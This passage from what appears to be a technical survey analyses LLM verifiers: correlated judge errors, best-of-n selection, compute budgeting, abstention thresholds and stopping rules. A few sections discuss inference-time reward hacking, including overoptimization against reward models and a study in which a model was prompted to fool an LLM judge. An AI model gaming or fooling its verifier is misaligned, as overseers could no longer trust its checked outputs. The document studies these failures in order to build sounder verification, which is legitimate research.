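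Kohli's estimate of two effective votes doesn't transfer directly to checking solutions, because the judges labelled sentences or compared responses and never had to accept or reject a single solution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) nevertheless repeats the estimate in a survey of verifiers used for training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 in another panel of ten judges, making the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier models, even when these came from different companies. Kohli's study and this one both find a large loss of information, but its size depends on the judges and the task.

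Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between judges in Kohli's panel. The average correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are from different families. Taking only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.9. These results may still be consistent with the advantage of cross-family verification, because Kohli had only two same-family pairs and compared judges with each other, not with a generator. A verifier from another family may help catch a generator's errors, while a third and fourth family add much less.

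### Chains of verifiers that share blind spots

A stricter way to combine verifiers is to accept an answer only if every verifier accepts it. If their errors are independent, this method quickly becomes reliable as verifiers are added. For example, if each verifier accepts all correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, five verifiers together accept only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the wrong answers.

Han shows how shared blind spots weaken this result. In his model, each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing any one check, and the checks are otherwise independent. The probability that a wrong answer passes k checks is the average of αᵏ over all wrong answers, and precision is

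p / (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

The next table compares independent verifiers with ones whose verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The individual verifiers are equally accurate in both columns.

| Number of checks | Precision if errors are independent | Precision if errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
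| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 20 times what a developer who assumes independence would estimate. The early checks remove the wrong answers that are easy to catch, leaving the ones that later checks are also most likely to accept. If every verifier in the chain accepts the same 10% of wrong answers, precision cannot exceed 91% at this pass rate, however many checks the developer adds.

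False rejections can make a long chain of checks worse than a short one. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. Precision rises from 69% with one check to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty, where the independence formula predicts nearly 100%. The example has more wrong answers than correct ones that almost always pass, so once the easy errors are gone, each further check removes a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones.

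Han tested these theoretical results only on simulated data. They assume that a single probability describes every check's verdict on a given answer, which fits repeated calls to one model better than a chain of different tools. Han recommends adding a check with different weaknesses, such as another kind of model or a program, instead of repeating a similar one.

Questioning the same model in different ways can provide some of this variety. Song and colleagues had Qwen2 models judge GSM8K solutions by the probability they gave to the word "Correct" and, separately, by a score they gave after writing out their reasoning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two methods raised accuracy by 5.3 and 2.8 points when used alone, and by 7.7 points when a solution had to pass both. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.4 and 2.1 points alone, and 3.1 points together. The eight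 different prompts that Naik and colleagues used to judge proofs may have helped for the same reason.

A developer can estimate the correlation in Han's model from two verdicts on each of a set of known wrong answers, provided that the answers came from the generator in use. Estimating the limit on precision takes far more data. In one simulation, Han compared verifiers that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers with verifiers that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. An endless chain would reach 91% precision in the first case and 100% in the second, but the two cases were hard to distinguish with five verdicts per answer and became clearly different only with fifty.

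## How much does a stronger verifier improve best-of-n selection?

Making a verifier reject more wrong answers improves selection slowly at first and then quickly. If a verifier accepts every correct program and, like the artificial verifiers in *Test-Time Self-Play*, rejects a chosen share of the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives its precision.

| Wrong programs rejected | Precision at a pass rate of 30% | Precision at a pass rate of 5% |
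|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 5% |
| 25% | 36% | 7% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 75% | 63% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% |

At a pass rate of 30%, raising the share of wrong programs that the verifier rejects from 0% to 25% adds 6 points of precision, while raising it from 75% to 95% adds 27. Precision depends on the share of wrong programs the verifier accepts, which the second increase cuts from 25% to 5%. A moderately strict verifier therefore improves precision only a little on a hard problem.

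When the verifier is weak, it may be better to improve the generator. *Test-Time Self-Play* proposes a method in which one version of Qwen3-8B writes practice problems related to the target problem, with tests, and another version trains on them. On LiveCodeBench problems that the original model solved less than 70% of the time, this method did better than the alternatives with every verifier, and its lead grew as the verifier weakened. With no verifier, it raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. It did not help when the original model almost never solved the problem, and training a model separately for each problem takes a lot of compute.

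### Narrowing the gap between two generators

Zhou and colleagues tested how much a real verifier can make up for a weaker generator. GPT-4o accepted or rejected each of a generator's 64 solutions to a problem, and they averaged its precision over problems. If GPT-4o rejected all 64, they used the generator's ordinary pass rate instead.

This measures the average accuracy of the accepted pool, which is the accuracy a system would get by submitting a random accepted solution. It is close to the ceiling in the success formula, so a system that draws only a few candidates may do worse. A system that submits the most common accepted answer may do better. Zhou and colleagues also scored the majority answer in a follow-up experiment and saw the same pattern.

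On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with average pass rates between 0.7 and 0.8, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. Filtering with GPT-4o reduced the difference to 2.5 points, closing about three quarters of the gap. The effect was smaller over all the problems in each domain, where filtering closed 30 to 50% of the gap for most pairs of generators.

#### Why weak-to-medium generators gain most

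The smaller model caught up because filtering helped it more. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by L, the gain in accuracy on a problem with pass rate p is

gain = Lp / (Lp + 1 − p) − p

The gain is largest when the pass rate p is 1/(1 + √L), where it equals (√L − 1)/(√L + 1). For L = 4.5, the multiplier in this report's first example, the gain peaks at 36 percentage points when the pass rate is 32%. It is 14 points at a pass rate of 5%, because wrong solutions still outnumber correct ones after filtering, and 8 points at 90%, because there are few wrong solutions to filter out.

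The multiplier also shrinks as generators improve. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, it is at most 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. If these averages held for a single problem, filtering could add at most 28 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5 for Qwen3-32B, whatever their pass rates. Zhou and colleagues found the largest gains for weak-to-medium generators in all three domains, on problems with average pass rates of at least 0.3.

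They also tested whether a developer could use the verifier's accuracy to choose a generator. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, they measured its balanced accuracy on solutions from three Gemma2 models, using half of the problems. Balanced accuracy was highest for the 2-billion-parameter model on easy problems, the 9-billion model on medium ones and the 27-billion model on hard ones. On the other half of the problems, the smaller models' filtered solutions were nearly as accurate as the largest model's on easy and medium problems and used less computation. On hard problems, the largest model was still more accurate. Balanced accuracy ignores how often the generator is right, so this method could favour a model that fails often but makes obvious mistakes, and testing three models from one family is not enough to rule that out.

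Pairing a small generator with a large verifier can also save money. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to check one of Qwen3-4B's solutions and 482 to write its own, and the two approaches were about equally accurate on the 181 problems. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a 2.5-fold saving. The saving holds only if the system checks one solution at a time and stops at the first acceptance, because checking all 64 would take over 12,000 tokens. The count also excludes the tokens GPT-4o has to read, including Qwen3-4B's solutions, which average 551 tokens each.

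### When a small verifier matches a large one

Zhou and colleagues compared the accuracy gains from two verifiers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The difference nearly disappeared on problems that the generator almost always or almost never solved, and for strong generators in general. In these cases, neither verifier raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points.

A stronger verifier can add little on very easy problems. If the generator is right 95% of the time, even a perfect verifier adds only 5 points. On very hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o both judge poorly. Both also accept many wrong solutions from strong generators. On language-reasoning problems, each accepted more than half of the strongest generator's wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-7B accepted slightly fewer of these than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o still had a small overall advantage because it accepted more correct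 solutions.

A small difference between two verifiers can therefore mean either that the weak one is good enough or that neither is useful. Suppose a generator is right half the time. If filtering raises its accuracy to 70% with the small verifier and 71% with the large one, the small one provides nearly the same gain for less money. If the figures are 51% and 52%, the developer would do better to spend the money on a different generator or another kind of check. To tell these cases apart, the developer also has to compare both verifiers with no verifier. The similar results from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B mostly reflect the second case, in which neither verifier helps much.

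Easy problems are a partial exception, because a small gain can remove a large share of the errors. If the pass rate is 90%, a verifier that adds 5 points halves the number of wrong answers, and one that adds 7 points removes 70% of them. That difference could justify a larger verifier if wrong answers have serious consequences.

GPT-4o's advantage over Qwen2.5-7B was much larger on problems that were hard but not among the hardest. Its balanced accuracy was clearly higher on one half of those problems, and it selected much better solutions on the other half. On the hardest problems, both differences were small. A small labelled test can therefore indicate whether the larger verifier is worth its price.

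### Choosing a selector for the task

A selector that works very well on one benchmark can do badly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, the combined verifier that Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) developed. Submitting the solution with the top Weaver score beat selection by LLM judges on MATH-500 but did worse than a single judge call on GPQA.

Repeated judge calls improved accuracy on GPQA but not on MATH-500, the opposite of Weaver's pattern. A developer who tested only on MATH-500 would choose Weaver and reject extra judge calls, and both choices would be wrong for GPQA.

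The number of attempts also matters. On SWE-bench Verified, discarding patches that a judge scored below 0.5 hurt results when the agent made only one attempt, because the system had no other patch to submit.

With two attempts, filtering can help. Let t be the probability that the judge accepts a correct patch and s the probability that it accepts any patch. The success formula shows that filtering beats submitting a random patch if

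t × (2 − s) > 1

In Iyengar's data, the judge accepted 77% of correct patches. If it did so on every issue, filtering two attempts would help only where the judge accepted fewer than about 70% of all patches. The judge would accept more than that on an issue the agent nearly always resolves, so filtering would still do harm there.

No single threshold is therefore best for every number of attempts. Averaged over 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 attempts, a fixed threshold of 0.5 resolved 2.6 percentage points fewer issues than the best threshold for each number of attempts, and using no verifier resolved 3.6 points fewer. With two or more attempts, submitting the top-scoring patch did better than even the best threshold, so a developer whose verifier gives scores may not need a threshold unless the system should sometimes submit nothing.

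### More samples or more checks?

A fixed compute budget must cover both drawing candidates and checking them. Suppose one check takes as much compute as drawing one candidate, and the budget is 64 units per problem. The system could draw 32 candidates and check each once, draw 16 and check each three times, or draw 6 and check each nine times. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is correct, while checking each one more times may improve the choice among them.

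Iyengar uses as a baseline a rule from Singhi and colleagues (2025) for splitting a budget between drawing solutions and checking them. Under this rule, the number of solutions grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the number of checks per solution grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, a system would draw 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one 2.5 times as often.

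Iyengar instead proposes a planner, SPLIT, that chooses a division for each setting. It starts with a pilot, usually 32 labelled samples for each of half the problems. From these it estimates how much pass rates vary between problems, how often different generators fail on the same ones, and how often the verifier errs. A plan specifies one or two generators and how many samples and checks to use. SPLIT predicts the accuracy of each possible plan with the success formula and picks the one with the highest prediction. The next table shows how many percentage points each method fell below the best plan in hindsight on the other half of the problems, averaged over budgets.

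| Problems and verifier | Planner | Rule of Singhi and colleagues | Always the strongest generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 12.35 |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | not tested | 0.94 |
| MATH-500, LLM judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | not tested |
| GPQA, LLM judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | not tested |

The two 12-point losses on MATH overstate the planner's advantage over the fixed rules. A sample from Llama-3-70B uses about eight times as much of the budget as one from Llama-3-8B, so the smallest budgets did not cover even one sample under the two fixed rules, and they submitted no answers. With a budget of 4 units, the planner drew three samples from the smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. Any sensible developer would also switch to the smaller model. Singhi and colleagues also designed their rule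 for a single generator, and the version in the table is Iyengar's adaptation. GPQA is a fairer test, and the planner's advantage there is about one point.

Singhi and colleagues' rule did slightly better than the planner on two rows of the table. The planner's lead over the strongest generator with public tests was not statistically significant, and it depends on prices. When all models cost the same per token, always using the strongest one worked best on CodeContests, and the planner scored about half a point lower.

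A planner with the wrong assumptions can also be little better than a fixed rule. For the SWE-bench thresholds, a planner that let the judge's error rates vary between issues came within 0.33 points of the best choice. One that assumed the same rates for every issue fell 2.36 points short, nearly as far as the fixed threshold of 0.5. Iyengar also tried choosing between the two planners automatically, which fell 0.56 points short.

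These comparisons leave out the work of running the pilot. On MATH-500, the pilot requires labeling 8,000 solutions, 32 for each of 250 problems. This is easy with an answer key but would be impractical for proofs that experts must read. The pilot and test problems also came from the same benchmark, whereas a developer's future problems may differ from those in the pilot.

#### Adding a second generator

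Giving some of the budget to a second generator helps less than the models' separate pass rates suggest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solve 38 of the 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing their samples raised accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with the 2.4 points the planner predicted and the roughly 5 points expected if the two models failed independently.

#### Dividing attempts between problems

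A system that stops at the first accepted answer can use the computation it saves on unsolved problems. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, this raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average with the same total computation.

*Give Up to Get More* examines which problems should receive extra attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one succeeds is p(1 − p)^k, which is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). The tenth attempt is therefore most useful on a problem with a 10% pass rate, where it has a 3.9% chance of producing the first correct answer. That chance is 0.9% at a pass rate of 1%, and 0.1% at a pass rate of 50%, because an earlier attempt has almost certainly succeeded. Giving the hardest problems the most attempts can waste much of the budget.

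To use this result, the system needs a rough estimate of which problems it can solve. When it had a related model's pass rates on the same problems, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27% at an average of 16 attempts per problem. Without such information, no method in the paper did better than giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn.

The improvement remained with a verifier that rejected 20% of correct answers but nearly disappeared with one that accepted 5% of wrong answers. On a problem with a 2% pass rate, the second verifier would accept about two and a half wrong answers for every correct one. Most of the problems the system set aside as solved would then have wrong answers.

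### Getting more from the same model

A developer can also strengthen a verifier without replacing the model behind it. An LLM judge that gives whole-number scores often gives two candidates the same score, even when its score probabilities slightly favor one of them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the candidate receives 4.4. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the candidate receives 4.1. A judge that reports only the most likely score would give both candidates a 4.

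The method uses 20 score levels, repeats each evaluation, and averages over three criteria. For programming agents, the criteria are whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs are free of errors. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and measured how often the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task. Going from 1 to 20 score levels raised this share from 73.1% to 77.5%. Going from 1 to 16 evaluations raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%, with diminishing returns because the verifier repeats some of its mistakes. Each criterion alone gave 75 to 76%, and all three together gave 78.3%.

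For one pair of attempts, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 evaluations and tied the two in the other 88, so breaking ties at random would pick the correct attempt 56% of the time. Scoring with the probabilities of 20 score levels picked it 77% of the time. These finer scores ranked the wrong attempt higher in 23 evaluations, which the ordinary judge never did, so part of the improvement comes from replacing ties with guesses that are usually right.

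Kwok and colleagues then used the verifier to choose among complete attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks on a single attempt, and selecting one of five attempts raised this to 86.5%. A perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%, so selection achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were one patch each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Selection raised accuracy from the models' average of 76.1% to 78.2%, a quarter of the possible gain, since a perfect verifier would have reached 84.4%. Always submitting Claude Opus 4.5's patch would have given 76.8%, so selection solved 7 more of the 500 issues than that simple rule would have.

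These gains are modest, but they came from a small model judging much stronger ones. Judging an agent's log may be easier than judging a mathematical solution, because the log can record whether the agent ran a test and what the result was. The system runs 24 evaluations for every pair of candidates it compares, eight on each of three criteria, and some of that compute could have gone toward more attempts.

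Scoring the candidates together can also improve selection. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* trains a small verifier on the generator's internal representations of all the candidates' final answers, so each score can depend on what the other candidates concluded. With 64 candidates from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this verifier selected a correct answer to 58.7% of the problems from AMC12, a school mathematics competition. The best verifier that scored candidates separately, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, reached 55.2%. A version of the new verifier that saw only one candidate at a time predicted correctness no better than a simpler baseline, which suggests that the improvement came from seeing the other candidates.

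Summing the reward model's scores for all candidates with the same answer lowered accuracy on every dataset, because a common wrong answer can get a higher total than a rare correct one. The joint verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, but it learns from labelled examples how much weight to give that share. Its advantage became clear only with 16 or more candidates. It scores 16 candidates in 0.006 seconds, compared with about 130 seconds for a language model that reads all the solutions and picks one. However, it works only when the developer has access to the generator's internal states.

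## When does drawing more samples make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted?

Iyengar's success formula treats a wrong answer as no worse than no answer, but a program with a hidden bug can do far more harm than no program.

With an accept-or-reject verifier, drawing more samples raises the chances of submitting a correct answer and a wrong one by the same factor, because both replace cases in which the verifier rejected every sample. In the earlier example with a pass rate of 30%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, going from one sample to sixteen raises the chance of a correct submission from 27% to 79%. The chance of a wrong submission rises from 7% to 21%, and the chance of submitting nothing falls from 66% to almost zero.

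### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and submitting nothing earns 0. If P is the precision, a submission is worth P − c(1 − P) on average, which is positive only when

P > c/(1 + c)

The break-even precision is 50% if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, 80% if the penalty is four times the reward, and 90% if it is nine times the reward. In the example above, precision is 79%. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 4, each submission loses about 0.03 on average, so the system would do slightly better by not submitting an answer.

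The expected value of drawing n samples is the average value of a submission times the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. If the pass rate and error rates for a problem are known, the best number of samples is therefore zero when a submission's average value is negative, and as many as the system can draw when it is positive. A limit in between makes sense only when the problem's difficulty is unknown.

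Suppose half of the problems have a pass rate of 60% and the other half 2%. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The system submits the first answer the verifier accepts, and a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4.

| Maximum samples | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Expected value per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3.5% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 43% | 6.1% | 0.19 |
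| 3 | 49% | 8.4% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 56% | 20% | −0.23 |
| No limit | 63% | 37% | −0.86 |

A limit of two samples is best, because an answer accepted on the third attempt is correct only 70% of the time, which is below the break-even point of 80%. Answers accepted on the first attempt are correct 90% of the time, and those accepted on the second, 82%. Accuracy falls because the verifier usually accepts an answer to an easy problem on the first or second attempt, so each rejection makes it more likely that the problem is hard. The probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% at the start to 71% after one rejection and 86% after two.

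A better verifier makes it worthwhile to draw more samples. If the verifier accepted only 1% of wrong answers, four samples would be best and the expected value would rise to 0.43. Knowing each problem's difficulty in advance would help about as much. With the original verifier, a system that skipped the hard half of the problems and drew as many samples as it needed for the rest would have an expected value of 0.42 per problem.

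### The best number of samples on HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues measured the same trade-off in 2024 with 200 programs from each model for every HumanEval task, again using the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones to judge correctness. For each limit K up to 200, they checked up to K programs in random order and submitted the first that passed. They scored a correct program 1 and no submission 0, and set the penalty for a wrong program at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orders and did not penalize computation.

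At a cost of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models shown, which were from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At a high enough cost, the best limit was zero, so the model should not attempt the tasks at all.

HumanEval resembles the two-part example, because most tasks are either easy or hard for a given model. Stroebl and colleagues built a simplified version for Llama 3.1 8B, with a pass rate of 87% on 58% of tasks and 13% on the rest, and tests that accept a quarter of wrong programs. In this version, the best limit is three samples if the penalty for accepting a wrong program is 0.7 times the value of accepting a correct one, two if it is equal to that value, and one if it is twice that value. Above about five times, even the first attempt loses value on average.

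The limit of five is specific to this benchmark and this penalty for wrong submissions. As K grew, the share of wrong submissions rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, whose best limits were much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference, so a developer would have to measure the best limit for each generator.

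In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted a solution, then had human experts recheck a random sample of the accepted solutions.

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that experts judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models that rechecked the solutions also found more errors as the number of attempts grew, but at most about half as many as the experts found. Rao and colleagues were especially concerned about correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, so the experts' figures may include solutions whose final answers were correct. The upward trend is therefore more useful here than the percentages.

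### Why the winning score is usually too high

If a system always submits its top-scoring candidate, extra samples can change which candidate it submits but not whether it submits one. They can make the submitted answer worse if the verifier gives its very highest scores to wrong answers, as verifier B did in the earlier example.

We can think of a score as the candidate's true quality plus an error. The candidate with the highest score is probably better than average, but its error is probably also in its favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this as a winner's curse, the economists' term for the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the prize. This can happen even if the generator isn't trying to exploit the verifier. In Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a language model prompted to fool an LLM judge failed to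 raise its scores, but searching honestly written candidates for overrated ones turned up large errors.

More samples increase the winner's expected error, but they may also increase its quality. Suppose quality and score are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Reddy M and Karmakar prove that the winner's expected quality is then ρ times its expected score. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 16 candidates has an expected score of 1.77 and quality of 0.88. The best of 1,000 has an expected score of 3.24 and quality of 1.62, so it is better even though its score overstates its quality by more.

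In this model, an imperfect verifier slows improvement but never reverses it. When N is large, an imperfect verifier needs roughly N^(1/ρ²) candidates to match a perfect verifier with N candidates. For N = 16 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 65,536. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that it can overstate the requirement by up to 24 times when N is this small, so a few thousand candidates could be enough.

### When the errors have heavy tails

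Drawing more samples can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if very large verifier errors are not rare enough. Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error, where quality is 1 for every correct candidate and 0 for every wrong one, and the errors of both follow the same distribution. A correct candidate then needs an error of s − 1 to score s, and a wrong one needs an error of s. Seeing a score of s therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by the likelihood of an error of s − 1 divided by the likelihood of an error of s.

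| Score | Normal errors (standard deviation 1) | Laplace errors (scale 1) | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Under the normal distribution, the likelihood of an error falls faster and faster as the error grows, so the higher the score, the less likely it is that the candidate is wrong. Under the Laplace distribution, each further unit of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor, so raising the score beyond 1 provides no additional evidence. Under Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails, the likelihood falls so slowly that an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9. An extreme score then provides almost no evidence about whether the candidate is correct.

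With a pass rate of 30%, drawing more samples eventually brings accuracy close to 100% under normal errors and to about 54% under Laplace errors. Under t errors, a candidate's chance of being correct peaks at 57% when its score is about 2.3, then falls back towards 30% as the score rises. With enough candidates, the system would then be no more accurate than if it had picked one at random.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove these three outcomes for any quality measure with a fixed range, provided the errors are independent of quality. If the errors depend on quality, normally distributed errors can also cause a reversal. In one of their simulations, the verifier ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but selection still got worse with more candidates because the poorest candidates had the most variable scores.

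Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case where correct and wrong candidates have normally distributed scores with different means and standard deviations. If correct candidates score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first improves and then falls towards zero. The average matters most in a small batch, whereas the spread determines the highest scores in a large one. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct score at roughly

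n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, with c for correct candidates and w for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and σ_c is 1, n* is about 23 when σ_w is 1.4, 260 when it is 1.3, and 270,000 when it is 1.2. A small error in measuring the spread therefore changes the forecast enormously. The formula also leaves out the pass rate, although wrong answers should catch up sooner when correct ones are rare. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale for the crossover, which is not the same as the number of samples that maximizes accuracy.

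### How often do real verifiers get worse?

The classic experiment is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As Reddy M and Karmakar summarize it, stronger optimization against a fixed reward model kept raising that model's score, while the true reward peaked and then fell. (The same can happen when the score is used for training.)

Reddy M and Karmakar reproduced the pattern in a small programming task. The target was a sequence of four arithmetic operations, and a candidate's true reward was the share of eight test cases it got right. A learned verifier predicted this reward without running the program, using its length and which operations appeared alone or next to each other. Selecting with this verifier improved the true reward up to about 512 candidates, but with 2,048 the reward fell to 0.10, only slightly above the 0.08 of a single random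 program. Selecting by running the programs reached 0.83. When they repeated the experiment with a much larger set of possible programs, the learned verifier's results levelled off instead of falling.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that ordinary best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as n grows. Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on GSM8K or MATH-500 with four reward models and up to 256 answers per problem, as long as the reward model saw both the question and the answer. When they hid the question from one of the reward models, Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 4 answers per problem and was 6 points lower at 256. The decline was no longer clear when they replaced the question with a placeholder, so the altered chat format may have contributed to the decline.

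They then examined 13 reward models on five public sets of problems, with 32 responses to each problem. The top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and problem set, all on the Python tasks of MBPP+. Eurus-RM-7B was most accurate with two candidates and had lost 5.9 points by 32. Three other models got worse from the second candidate onwards, each losing between 7.6 and 17.1 points in total.

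A reversal is possible with real reward models but was uncommon in this test. Problems could still appear in larger batches, because the test's batches of 32 responses contained few candidates with extreme scores. If a reward model fails only on the top 0.1% of candidates, a batch of 32 has about a 3% chance of including at least one of them, while a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that accuracy will keep rising beyond the number of candidates tested.

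### Abstaining and stopping early

A system can avoid some wrong submissions by abstaining unless an answer's chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when the penalty c for a wrong answer is 4. With the normal errors in the table and a pass rate of 30%, the system should submit only candidates that score above about 2.7. With the Laplace or t errors, no candidate is 80% likely to be correct at any score, so the system should never submit an answer. Raising the score threshold would not help, and under t errors it would eventually make the accepted answers less reliable.

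Another remedy is to limit the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled problems to choose a limit for each combination of reward model and task, and the other half to test it. They applied a limit only if the top-scoring responses in the first half were correct less often than average. Compared with always choosing from 32 candidates, this improved accuracy by 9.2 points on the six problematic combinations and by less than one point over all 65. The share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly was about as good as the check on top-scoring responses at identifying which combinations needed a limit, so a developer may not need that separate check to spot the risk.

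Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They fit two normal distributions to the candidates' scores, assume the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers, and use n* to decide when to stop. That assumption fails if the wrong answers score higher on average, which is when selection does the most damage. Gui and colleagues found that a different measure, based only on the spread of the top scores, was worse than chance at predicting which cases needed a limit. Their result doesn't test Yano and colleagues' rule directly, but it is a reason to check any label-free rule against some known answers.

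Changing the score may let a system keep drawing candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this with pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that treats uncertain estimates as low. On GSM8K, its method kept improving as the number of samples grew, while ordinary best-of-n declined.

### Stopping with a bound on wrong acceptances

The calculations so far assume that the generator draws each candidate independently. Many systems instead give the generator the verifier's feedback and have it try again. The generator may then shift towards wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so error rates measured on independent samples no longer apply.

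*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) proposes a stopping procedure that limits wrong acceptances even in this case. The procedure requires past runs in which the correctness of every candidate is known. At each round of a new run, it compares the latest verifier scores with the scores of known wrong candidates from the same round of the past runs. This comparison produces an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the new candidate is wrong, so a large e-value is evidence that the candidate is correct.

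The e-value can be pictured as the payout of a bet. The procedure hides the new candidate's scores among those of, say, 99 wrong candidates and divides one unit of money among the 100 positions, putting more on scores that look typical of correct candidates. It then pays out 100 times the money placed on the new candidate's position. If the new candidate is also wrong, nothing distinguishes its position from the others, so the average payout can't exceed 1.

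Suppose the run has at most 50 rounds and the developer wants the chance of a wrong first acceptance to be at most 10%. The simplest rule is to accept the first candidate whose e-value is at least 500. A wrong candidate's e-value averages at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 500 is at most 1 in 500. Over 50 rounds, the chance that any wrong candidate reaches 500 is at most 50/500, or 10%. This bound holds even if the rounds are not independent, so the generator can adapt to feedback in any way.

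This rule is very strict because a payout can't exceed the number of positions in the bet. A comparison with 99 wrong candidates, for example, could never reach 500. Hegazy and colleagues use a method that can also combine evidence from several candidates, and they relax the threshold as far as the target error rate allows, using a second set of labelled runs. In a simulation where the verifier gradually began to favour a wrong target, the relaxed procedure had an average error of 8.2%, below the 10% target rate.

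The guarantee requires the runs used to calculate the e-values and the new run to be independent draws from the same distribution. The runs used to relax the threshold must be exchangeable with the new run, meaning that their order carries no information. A developer who replaces the generator or moves to harder problems would therefore need new labelled runs. The bound is an average over runs, so it could hold overall but fail badly on one type of problem.

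The procedure limits the expected share of accepted candidates that are wrong, but it counts a run that accepts nothing as having no errors. If it accepts at most one candidate per run, a target of 10% means that no more than 10% of all runs end in a wrong submission. A system that submits an answer in only a fifth of its runs could meet this target even if half of its submissions were wrong. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, those submissions would lose value on average, so the developer also needs to check what share of submissions are correct.

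Hegazy and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data and on protein design, where each of two generators produced 300 labelled runs of 30 rounds. They did not test it on language-model reasoning.

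## What happens when a verifier's errors enter training?

If a verifier wrongly accepts an answer at selection time, one user receives a wrong answer. If it does so during training, the generator becomes more likely to write answers of that kind. Training that uses a verifier's verdicts as rewards is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it as a loop of four steps:

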